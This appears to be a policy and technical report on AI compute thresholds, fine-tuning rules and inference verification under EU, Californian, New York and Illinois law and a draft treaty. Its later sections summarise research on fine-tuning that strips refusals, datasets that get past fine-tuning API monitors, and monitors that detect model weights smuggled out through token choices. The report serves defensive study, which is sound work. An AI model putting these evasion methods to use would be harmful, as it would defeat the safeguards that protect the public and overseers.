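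| Duty | Where | What training records could prove | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the regulator of a covered model | EU | That the provider had to notify | The regulator's own files |
| File a disclosure statement before developing or operating a covered model | New York, Illinois | That the developer had trained a covered model | The state's register; company accounts |
| Test the model and assess its risks | EU; the states, through the developer's published framework | Not whether the developer ran tests, though an inspector with the weights could repeat them | Test reports; audits in Illinois; the regulator's own tests in the EU |
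| Reduce the risks | EU; the states, through the framework | Removal of dangerous data; safety training | Records of filters and account checks while people use the model |
| Protect the weights | EU; the states, through the framework | Nothing | Security inspections and audits |
| Report serious incidents | All four | Nothing | Company reports, whistleblowers, victims |
| Report on risks from the company's internal use of its models | California, New York, Illinois | Nothing | Regular summaries from the company, normally every three months |
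| Publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model | California, New York, Illinois | Nothing | The company's website |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | California, New York, Illinois | Whether statements about the training are true | Internal documents; whistleblowers |

Of these duties, the duty to notify the Commission is the closest to a rule about training. If a provider's records show that it used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and it never notified the Commission, it broke the law. The other duties mostly concern what a company does with a finished model, so even a perfect training record would be enough to check compliance with only parts of them.

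Of the European duties, training records are most useful for checking the public summary of training content, which does not depend on the compute trigger. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists this summary among the duties of *all* general-purpose providers. A transcript of the kind Shavit describes could show whether the summary was accurate about most of the data, but not about a handful of documents.

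### Who checks the duties

Until the EU has a formal standard, a provider can show that it complies with the AI Act by following an approved code of practice. A provider that follows neither has to show the Commission another adequate means of complying. Either way, the process starts with the company's own account. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover, as The Next Web reported that month. A regulator's own test is much better evidence about the model than a company's summary, but it reveals less about how the company protects its weights or whether it hides incidents.

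The Act also covers some models that never go on sale. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that an exemption for models used purely for internal processes does not extend to those with systemic risk. However, customers and outside researchers can't test these internal models because they have no access to them.

California depends more heavily on what companies say. Anyone can check whether a developer has published its framework, but checking whether the developer follows it is much harder, because the framework covers matters such as internal use, security and incident response. The developer may redact the published version to protect trade secrets or security, as long as it keeps the full version for five years. The act protects employees who assess or manage risks if they report a violation, and they may be the state's best source of information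 about compliance.

California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, while New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours. But all three states count a theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A developer may therefore have no duty to report a theft while it could still do something about it.

New York's main addition is the disclosure statement, which companies file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement names the company, its larger owners and its contact people, but doesn't list its chips or training runs. However, the office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so it could presumably ask for compute totals. A first violation of the act can cost a large developer up to $1 million, and later ones up to $3 million each.

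From January 2028, Illinois will also require every large frontier developer to pay an independent firm to audit its compliance once a year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no equivalent requirement. Under the engrossed bill, the auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including whatever the developer redacted from its public documents. The developer may require the auditor to read this material on site and may restrict note-taking, but may not tie the fee to the audit's result. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as part of a wider move from self-reporting to verification.

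That seems right for the duties, but it does little to verify whether a developer has crossed the compute threshold that triggers them. A developer hires an auditor only after it accepts that the law covers it. One that used 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP but recorded 9 × 10²⁵ would not hire an auditor, and no official would be measuring its compute.

None of the four laws requires anyone to monitor chips, log data-centre workloads or repeat part of a training run. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions in the state's law, and it must consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered. Under the current definitions, a model below 10²⁶ FLOP needs no transparency report, and most of the Claude models of 2026 were below that threshold.

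### A treaty that limits the run

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, so the example model would be illegal. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission.

Between those two figures, a government must report each run in advance to the treaty's inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, with all the code, access to the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing. The inspectorate can then ask for intermediate copies of the model and pause the run if it finds worrying abilities. The developer may use only training methods on an approved list. So the 10²² FLOP threshold also triggers duties, but almost all of them concern the run, and training records could prove compliance with most of them.

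Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models' capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. They chose a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP because it is slightly below the compute of strong 2025 models, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴, which leaves some margin for better algorithms. Their proposed treaty counts operations in the number format the developer used or in their 16-bit equivalent, whichever gives the higher total, so switching to 8-bit arithmetic doesn't allow extra training. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's inspectorate could tighten a threshold immediately for up to thirty days, whereas California's Department of Technology can only send the legislature a recommendation.

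The treaty sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, which includes any further training of a model that existed before the treaty. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025, many of them free to download. Governments can't stop people from running those models, but they may be able to stop large modifications. Without the separate limit, a developer could take a model already trained with 10²⁶ FLOP and train it with almost 10²⁴ more.

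### Why sixteen chips

A limit in FLOP doesn't tell inspectors where to look. The treaty therefore also limits how much computing power anyone may keep outside their view:

days to reach a limit = limit in FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per chip per day)

If unmonitored clusters are small enough, a forbidden training run on one takes too long to be worthwhile. The treaty requires any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Governments have 120 days to find and register these clusters, listing their locations and any serial numbers, and must update the register at least every 90 days. They need the inspectorate's approval to move the chips and can destroy them only under its supervision. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site or a fast network, or work together on a job, so an owner can't avoid the rules by spreading them over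 several rooms.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty compares them to a well-funded university laboratory's cluster, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic at 50 per cent utilisation, would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. With 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent utilisation, as in the earlier examples, the same chips would need 18 days and five years. Under either set of assumptions, an unregistered cluster is poorly suited to training a forbidden new model.

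The post-training limit is less secure. The same 16 chips can perform 10²³ FLOP in 73 days under the faster assumptions and in six months under the slower ones, so someone could break the limit without owning a cluster that had to be registered. Lowering the registration threshold to 8 H100-equivalents, which Scher and colleagues consider, would only double the time.

A lower threshold would also make the register harder to enforce, because smaller clusters are harder to find. This is partly why the treaty sets the threshold at 16. For small clusters, the treaty relies on sales records, police work and informants.

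### Free inference, restricted research

Under the proposed treaty, registered chips could keep running existing models. The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every intellectual task. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues saw little sign that anyone could get much closer to it just by running the models that existed then. Allowing this use also gives countries a reason to join, because members would not sell AI chips to countries that stayed out.

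Training is also easier to check, because an inspector needs to know only whether the chips are training a new model, not what an existing one is writing. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than inference did, so slow cables could allow inference but prevent training. If inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing, the owner has to switch them off.

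This arrangement depends on existing models staying fairly harmless, and the draft's lack of inference controls may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues write that governments would have to control inference as well if AI could substantially automate AI development. If AI's own work accounts for much of the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic, a treaty signed now would need those controls.

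A cap on compute restrains only one source of progress, and algorithmic research is another. As algorithms improve, training takes less compute, so the largest cluster that inspectors can safely ignore shrinks. If it shrank by a factor of 3 a year, it would fall from 16 H100s to less than one in three years. A single discovery could cause much of that drop at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress.

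The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- better ways of training general-purpose models
- methods for training across scattered, unmonitored sites
- advances in making AI chips
- more powerful or more efficient chip designs.

The inspectorate would allow some of this work to continue under supervision and ban the rest, along with teaching or publishing it. Work on applications such as medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted.

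Earlier arms treaties often left out what inspectors couldn't check. The 1963 test ban, for example, permitted underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, include a hard-to-verify rule on research because they think the rules that are easier to verify would soon stop working without it.

### Other treaty proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compare this draft with seven other proposals. Four of the eight set no thresholds because they deal with verification methods and leave the numbers to negotiators. Besides Scher and colleagues' proposal, the ones that set thresholds are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025. Some also limit processing speed, given here as the equivalent number of H100s running at their full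 rated speed.

| Proposal | Training ban above | Licence or monitoring above | Speed ban above | Licence or monitoring by speed above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for post-training) | 10²² FLOP | None | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 100,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s |

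The effect of a compute threshold depends on the rule attached to it, and laws and proposals attach different rules to 10²⁵ FLOP. In the EU, exceeding it triggers a set of safety duties. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence, as would Aguirre, while Al Ramiah and colleagues would forbid the training run.

The bans' compute thresholds differ by a factor of 1,000, and the higher ones are much easier to enforce because they allow larger training runs. At 40 per cent utilisation, a hidden facility with 10,000 H100s could break the lowest ban in three days but would need about eight years to break the highest. Under the higher bans, a licensed developer could still carry out runs ten times as large as the American states' trigger.

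Licensing clusters also does more to enforce the training rule in some proposals than in others. In *A Narrow Path*, a cluster just too slow to need a licence would take eight years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so anyone able to break the training rule in a reasonable time would already need a licence for their cluster. Under Aguirre's numbers, a cluster just below the licensing threshold would take less than ten months, so the regulator would depend on the developer to report the run, much as California does now.

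Koopmanschap and Barten also list the means of enforcement in each proposal. Only Scher and colleagues would move chips into monitored facilities. Miotti and colleagues would search for hidden sites with satellites, aircraft and electricity records, and Scher and colleagues add whistleblowers and interviews. Neither Aguirre nor Al Ramiah and colleagues list a way of finding hidden sites. This may be tolerable for Aguirre's ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, because a secret project would have to be enormous to break it. The omission is more serious for Al Ramiah and colleagues, because a hidden facility of 1,000 H100s, small enough for satellites to miss, could break their ban in less than ten months.

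## Rules on fine-tuning

Many rules use "fine-tuning" for both jobs that take a few hours on a rented server and jobs that take weeks on thousands of chips, though the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a separate limit for post-training. An inspector can find the large jobs in much the same way as a pretraining run, but nobody can find the small ones that way, and a small job is enough to change how a model behaves.

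### Large and small jobs

Fine-tuning the example model on 100 million tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1.8 H100-days. Someone could repeat the job more than 16,000 times before the total reached a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. Satellite searches can't help find such a job, because they become unreliable below about 10,000 chips.

The compute used to train models after pretraining has grown very quickly. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI. Developers then began training models to reason. DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 10 per cent on a mathematics competition before reinforcement learning and 71 per cent after. The reinforcement learning used a fifth as much compute as the model's pretraining. Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four-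 or fivefold a year for pretraining.

The highest public figures for fine-tuning's share of compute come from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. In March 2026, Cursor released Composer 2, which it had built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Digital Applied (2026) quotes a post by Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, saying that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same base two months later, and handyai (2026), in *Model Drop*, puts Cursor's share of that model's compute at 85 per cent.

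| Model | Share of training compute spent after the base model's pretraining |
|---|---|
| Typical model when the EU drafted the AI Act | 1 to 10% |
| DeepSeek's R1-Zero | about 17% |
| xAI's Grok 4 | about half |
| Cursor's Composer 2 | about 75% |
| Cursor's Composer 2.5 | about 85% |

The two Cursor figures cover everything Cursor did to the base model, including some further pretraining, so they don't indicate how much OpenAI or Anthropic spend on reinforcement learning. But they show that fine-tuning by an outsider can be bigger than the original training.

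Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion of its weights on each token. If Moonshot trained it on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1, the base model took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Cursor added roughly 8.6 × 10²⁴ to make Composer 2. Cursor's training would occupy 10,000 H100s for 25 days at 40 per cent utilisation.

The real number of chip-days was probably higher, because reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently. In a study of research costs, Epoch AI assumes utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning but only 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning. This helps inspectors somewhat, since the same number of FLOP occupies more chips or takes longer. At those rates, 16 H100s would need one to four years to do 10²³ FLOP of reinforcement learning, compared with six months at 40 per cent utilisation.

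Large post-training runs are big enough for monitoring to enforce rules about them, but their content is harder to check than that of pretraining runs because the model generates much of the data during training.

### When a modified model counts as a new one

Most legal duties are tied to a particular model, but developers keep changing their models. A law therefore has to specify which changes produce a new model and who is responsible for it.

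In the EU, the rules on changing a model depend on who changes it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model begins with its large pretraining run, and any later changes by the same provider count as part of that model, even after release. The provider must keep the documents and risk assessments up to date but doesn't have to start them again for each version.

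Someone else who modifies the model becomes a provider, with duties of their own, only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test for this is

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

For the example model, a third is 4 × 10²³ FLOP. A modifier would have to train on about 670 billion tokens to use that much compute, which would take 12 days on 1,000 H100s. The job with 100 million tokens uses 0.015 per cent of that compute.

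If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the test instead uses a third of a legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original counts as a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP if it doesn't. So if the developer of the example model kept its compute secret, a modifier could become a provider with a twelfth as much training as it would otherwise need.

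The Commission made the test relative because a given amount of new data takes more compute to learn in a larger model. A fixed FLOP threshold would be stricter on people who modify large models than on people who make the same change to small ones. For the most part, the new provider only has to document the modification and its data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too, and the new provider has to notify the Commission, test the model, secure it and report incidents.

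The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms the one-third test and adds that most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold. In July 2025 the Commission thought that few modifications might meet it at that time. Eight months later, Composer 2 used three times its base model's compute by Robinson's figure, or nine times the threshold. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

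A threshold of one third of the original compute seems a reasonable test of whether somebody has done a lot of work on a model, but it is a poor test of whether they have made it dangerous. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, compare three families of models before and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning always used less than a tenth of the original compute, yet it could raise scores a good deal, particularly on narrow tasks such as mathematics. A person who fine-tunes a model on exploit code wants that kind of narrow improvement.

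The Commission's reasoning seems to make the original provider responsible for such cases. The Commission holds those who make large modifications responsible because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how their changes will affect the model's systemic risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications and allow for them when assessing the model.

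An assessor could also compare what the original and modified models do. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, has studied this as a way of deciding when a modified model is legally new. The assessor could compare the models' scores across a range of abilities or their answers to individual questions, or could fall back on indirect measures such as compute and data. The centre reports that it's hard to say how much change should count. For AI *systems*, meaning products built around a model, the Act already has a test that doesn't mention compute. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), someone who modifies a system in a way that makes it high-risk may become its provider. Both tests would catch a small but dangerous change if somebody shows the modified model to an assessor.

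California's SB 53 requires a company to publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified" frontier model. However, the bill's text in AGORA lets a large developer set out in its own safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough.

### Adding up successive runs

A developer could also avoid a threshold by dividing the training into pieces. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer with a model just below a threshold. Training a larger model from scratch would exceed it, so the developer instead continues to train the existing model, using an amount of compute that is also below the threshold. President Biden's executive order was unclear about whether the second amount counted.

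Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, as in the EU, and a model goes through three runs:

- pretraining: 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- further pretraining on code: 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- reinforcement learning: 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

No run exceeds the EU threshold of 10²⁵, but the runs total 1.1 × 10²⁵. A rule applied to each run separately would not cover the model. The EU and California both add the runs together, but their rules differ in how they treat the companies involved. California's threshold is 10²⁶, so the same example applies there if every figure is multiplied by ten.

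| Who trains the model | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| One company does all three runs | The total counts. The company must notify the Commission | The total counts. The company is a frontier developer |
| One company pretrains; a second does the later runs as a single modification | The second adds 57% of the original compute, becomes the provider and must notify the Commission | The result is a frontier model, but neither company has used 10²⁶ operations itself |
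| Three companies do one run each | Each later company adds less than a third, so neither becomes a provider under the indicative test | The result is a frontier model, but no company has used 10²⁶ operations itself |

The Californian result comes from two definitions. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. A frontier *developer* is a person who trained such a model and who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power to train it. Read literally, these definitions could allow a frontier model to have no frontier developer, and therefore nobody with a duty to report on it. A court might read the definitions together and attribute the earlier company's compute to the later one. But the wording looks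 deliberately chosen to spare companies that only adapt other people's models.

The EU's gap is narrower because it appears only when the later work is spread over several companies, or perhaps over several modifications by one company, since the guidelines don't specify whether to add one company's modifications together. The one-third test is also only indicative, and the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk regardless of its compute.

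SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have created a new covered model. Pistillo and Villalobos add that the final bill also required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million. The rule would have covered someone who did extensive fine-tuning on a model already above 10²⁶ operations, but not someone whose fine-tuning took a model from just below that figure to just above it.

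Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only if it exceeds 15 per cent of the original compute. They chose this level because they found a statistically significant performance gain of about 2 per cent when fine-tuning reached 14.4 per cent. A minimum like this spares regulators from counting every small job, but it has to apply to the total compute of the later runs. Otherwise the developer in the example could replace its two later runs with four of 10²⁴ FLOP, each about 14 per cent of the original, and none would count.

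To add runs together, a Verifier has to know which model each run started from. Shavit's rule that new models start from reproducible random weights would help, because the Prover would have to name the ancestor of any run that didn't start that way. Without such a rule, the ancestry may stay hidden. Cursor didn't mention Kimi K2.5 when it announced Composer 2, and according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), the connection became known only after Kimi employees examined the model. On the rough estimate above, Composer 2 took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, which is over the EU threshold, but anyone who knew only about Cursor's part would have put it at 8.6 × 10²⁴, which is under it.

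### What goes into the total

Even for a single company, the total depends on which computations count. The European Commission asks providers to count, as a rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate private training data, even data the provider discards. If a model writes 100 solutions and the provider trains on the best ten, the compute used to write all 100 counts.

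Several large items stay out:

- compute used to generate data that is publicly accessible
- tests of the model
- experiments that only teach the staff something
- the training of reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning
- the training of a parent model from which the new one is distilled.

Some of these exclusions are hard to avoid. An inspector can't expect a developer to know how much compute it took to generate text found on the internet. But a developer could exploit the first exclusion by publishing its own generated data. In the earlier example, more than three-quarters of the compute went into having a model write 1 trillion tokens of solutions. As the guidelines are worded, publishing those solutions would remove all of that compute from the total.

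Epoch AI objects that a plain sum treats every operation as equally useful. It estimates that OpenAI turned GPT-4o into o1 with less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed that o1 came from GPT-4o. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, rose from 48 to 77 per cent, partly because o1 reasons for longer when it answers. Spending the same compute on more pretraining would have changed almost nothing. A regulator could give reinforcement learning a higher weight in the sum, but the right weight would be hard to choose. Grok 4, for example, seems to have gained much less from each operation of its post-training.

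Providers' estimates also only have to be accurate to within 30 per cent, so a provider can in good faith report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that took 1.04 × 10²⁵. This error matters less than the choice of which compute to count, because a model just over the threshold is about as capable as one just under it.

### Whether safeguards survive

None of this accounting covers small fine-tuning jobs. Even if nobody can stop people from fine-tuning a downloaded model, its developer might still build it so that fine-tuning doesn't easily make it dangerous.

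The usual safeguard is to train a model to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning can easily undo this. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. They also found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened the safeguards somewhat, so a person could break a rule against removing safeguards without meaning to.

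Researchers have since tried to design refusals that survive fine-tuning, but it is difficult to tell whether they have succeeded. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined several of these defences and found that details of the test could make them look much more durable than they were. A defence that survives its designers' own tests may fail against a slightly different attack.

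Filtering the pretraining data has worked better. The idea is that a model can't easily reveal what it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary data and some on data with text about biological threats removed. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on relevant text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, whereas earlier defences added after pretraining had usually failed within a few dozen steps. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities from the filtering.

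That is a large improvement, and inspectors can enforce filtering by monitoring training because it is part of the pretraining run. A Verifier with a trustworthy transcript can sample the data and check that the developer filtered it. A rule about training can therefore give some protection against fine-tuning, even though inspectors can't see the fine-tuning itself.

It is less clear how much protection filtering provides. Fine-tuning a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or nine hours on one H100. For the example model, it would take a little over five H100-days. Even if an attacker needed several times as much compute, monitoring for large clusters would not detect them. Filtering mainly makes the attacker find a great deal of suitable text and know what to do with it.

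O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool, so an attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. They tested knowledge of biology, where dangerous facts are fairly easy to separate from the rest. Hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, so it would probably be harder to filter out without making the model worse at programming.

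A developer can also fine-tune its own model for harm before releasing the weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model was still less capable than OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "high" risk level in both fields. Compared with existing open-weight models, it might have added slightly to what people could do in biology, without substantially advancing the frontier.

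A rule could require the original provider to produce this kind of evidence, and a regulator with the weights could repeat the test. But the provider can test only with the methods it knows at the time. After release, people can keep fine-tuning the model for years with better methods and data, and the provider can't recall it.

### Three places to enforce a rule

A rule on small fine-tuning runs can be enforced only if someone other than the customer is involved in the fine-tuning. Depending on where the customer does the work, that could be the developer or a cloud provider, or there could be no one else involved.

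| Where the fine-tuning happens | What the operator can see | What the operator can do | What can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's fine-tuning service | The account, the training data, the new weights and, later, how the customer uses them | Refuse the data, test the new model, close the account | Harmful training hidden in harmless-looking data |
| A cloud provider | The account, the number and type of chips, the hours; on a hosted training platform, also the base model and the data | Report large jobs, refuse customers, keep records | Small jobs on rented chips |
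| The user's own machine | Nothing, because there is no outside operator | Nothing | Everything, unless the user publishes the model or somebody informs |

The developer's own fine-tuning service is by far the best place to enforce rules on fine-tuning, because the modified weights normally stay on the developer's servers and it is clear who must comply. The European Commission notes in its guidelines that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who has modified a model through such a service, which suggests that the developer could remain responsible for the modified model.

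Even when fine-tuning runs through a provider's service, checking each training example isn't enough. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that a set of examples can teach a model to give harmful answers even if no single example looks harmful. Their attack worked on OpenAI's service and got past an improved monitor they had built, which caught other attacks. They argue that any defence that judges examples one at a time has this weakness. A service can look for patterns across a whole dataset or a customer's whole history, or offer fine-tuning only to vetted customers. It can also test each modified model before the customer uses it, though a test may miss behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances.

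How much a cloud provider knows about a job depends on what it sells. If it rents out bare machines, it knows who the customer is, which chips they use and what they are billed. It could report a job like Cursor's, which would have used thousands of chips for weeks. But a rule that made providers report every job as small as the one with 100 million tokens would overwhelm the regulator with reports on ordinary customers. To learn more, the provider would have to inspect its customers' data, which many customers have good reasons to encrypt.

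A hosted training platform is closer to the developer's service. Cursor used one for Composer 2. According to a Kimi team statement reproduced in Willison (2026), Cursor accessed the Kimi model through Fireworks AI's reinforcement learning and inference platform, as part of an authorised commercial partnership. Such a platform has to load the base model and process the training data, so it can record which model a customer started from and how much compute the customer added. Both are needed to apply the one-third test. A regulator could ask platforms for this information without inspecting anyone's data. A customer could avoid this record by downloading the open weights and renting bare machines instead.

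When someone fine-tunes a model on their own machine, evidence of it appears only afterward, if at all. The Kimi employees could examine Composer 2 because Cursor was selling it to the public, but someone who fine-tunes a model for a private purpose doesn't have to show it to anyone.

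## Rules on inference and how they could be checked

Running a model takes even less hardware than fine-tuning it. The example model uses 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token it writes, so a million tokens, enough to fill several books, take 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. One H100 can do that in a little over eight minutes at 40 per cent utilisation, and inspectors are unlikely to notice such a short run. A service that writes a trillion tokens a day with the same model needs 2 × 10²³ FLOP a day, or about 5,850 H100s running around the clock. Inspectors can visit the data centres that hold those chips, attach instruments and ask for records.

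### Mass deployment and single uses

Rules on mass deployment concern what a service does over millions of replies. For example, a law might require a model to pass risk tests before the public can use it, or require the operator to keep certain filters on. Rules on single uses, such as a ban on using AI to plan a cyberattack, concern what one person does with one answer.

The figure of 5,850 chips is probably too low. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that chip utilisation is typically three to five times lower when writing text than when reading a prompt, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for memory. If utilisation is 40 per cent for reading, the trillion-token service needs roughly 17,500 to 29,000 H100s.

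Anyone can find a mass service through its users, even if its chips are hard to notice. A service with ten million daily users who each use 10,000 tokens produces a tenth as much text. By the simple arithmetic, it needs fewer than 600 H100s, which draw well under a megawatt and would fit in an ordinary building. Large-scale use without customers is harder to spot, for example when a company runs many copies of a model on its own research. Inspectors can detect that only if they already know about the data centre.

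The world's capacity for AI inference is also growing faster than its raw computing power. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do nearly 1.8 times as much of this work as a year before. If a regulator limited mass deployment by capping an operator's FLOP, the cap would loosen at about that rate unless the regulator lowered it.

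Existing compute thresholds don't count inference. Ansari examined the thresholds in the EU's AI Act, the revoked American executive order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and none imposes a duty based on how much inference an operator runs. Ansari also points out that the company running a model is often not the one that trained it, so a rule on inference has to specify which company must comply.

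### Re-running a sample of answers

If a company tells a regulator that an approved model writes all of its replies, the regulator could pick some replies at random, run the approved model on the same prompts and compare the results. This comparison is difficult because language models choose their words partly by chance. At each position, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the server then draws one token at random using those probabilities.

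Computers, however, produce their random numbers from a seed, a short starting value, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. In one common method, the server adds a random offset g to the logarithm of each token's probability p and picks the highest sum:

chosen token = the token with the largest (log p + g)

Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and offsets of 0.2 and 0.9. The server adds each offset to the natural log of the token's probability, which gives −0.31 and −0.02, and picks the token with the higher sum, in this case the less likely one. Anyone who repeats the step with the same weights, text and seed gets the same offsets and, nearly always, the same token.

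Rinberg and colleagues used this principle to build a check against the theft of model weights. An intruder who controls a company's inference servers could smuggle out the weights by hiding them in the wording of ordinary replies. To detect this, the company logs every prompt, reply and seed, and an isolated machine with a trusted copy of the model checks a random selection. The machine reads the prompt and the finished reply in a single pass, which gives the probabilities at every position, and then checks the choice made at each one. This takes a fifth to a third as much chip time as producing the reply, because reading is more efficient than writing.

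Rounding complicates this check, as it does when an inspector repeats part of a training run. In the experiments, rounding left the choice open for about 2 per cent of tokens, because two sums were almost equal. The checker has to accept any token that an honest server might have picked, so the intruder can hide information only in the choice among those tokens. If the checker would accept n tokens at some position, the choice carries at most log₂ n bits, which is zero for one token and one bit for two. With no check, a choice from a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens could carry about 17 bits.

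The researchers tested the method on four open-weight models, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, it cut the information that an intruder could smuggle out to less than 0.5 per cent, slowing theft at least 200-fold. A thief who could otherwise take a one-terabyte model in a day would need more than 200 days. The paper's list of contributions gives the false-positive rate as 0.01 per cent, but its abstract gives 10⁻², or 1 per cent. Even the lower rate would be a problem if it applies to each token, because about one in ten honest replies of 1,000 tokens would contain a false alarm.

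Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, deal with this by adding up evidence over many replies. Their monitor starts with a score of 1 and raises an alarm if the score reaches 200. It raises the score when a reply contains a mismatch that rounding is unlikely to explain, and otherwise lowers it or leaves it unchanged. The researchers first measure how often honest replies contain such mismatches, then set the adjustments so that an honest server's score doesn't rise on average. Such a server then has at most a 1 in 200 (0.5 per cent) chance of reaching 200, however long it runs. They allow another 0.5 per cent for the chance that the first measurement was too low, so the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent.

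They tested this on four models with simulated streams of 250 replies. When the attacker didn't know the seeds, the monitor caught every attack stream, after a median of 6 to 14 replies, and never flagged an honest server. The 2025 method missed all of these attacks and flagged every honest stream. That comparison is a little unfair, because Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine evidence, and the follow-up raised an alarm at the first token their method classed as dangerous.

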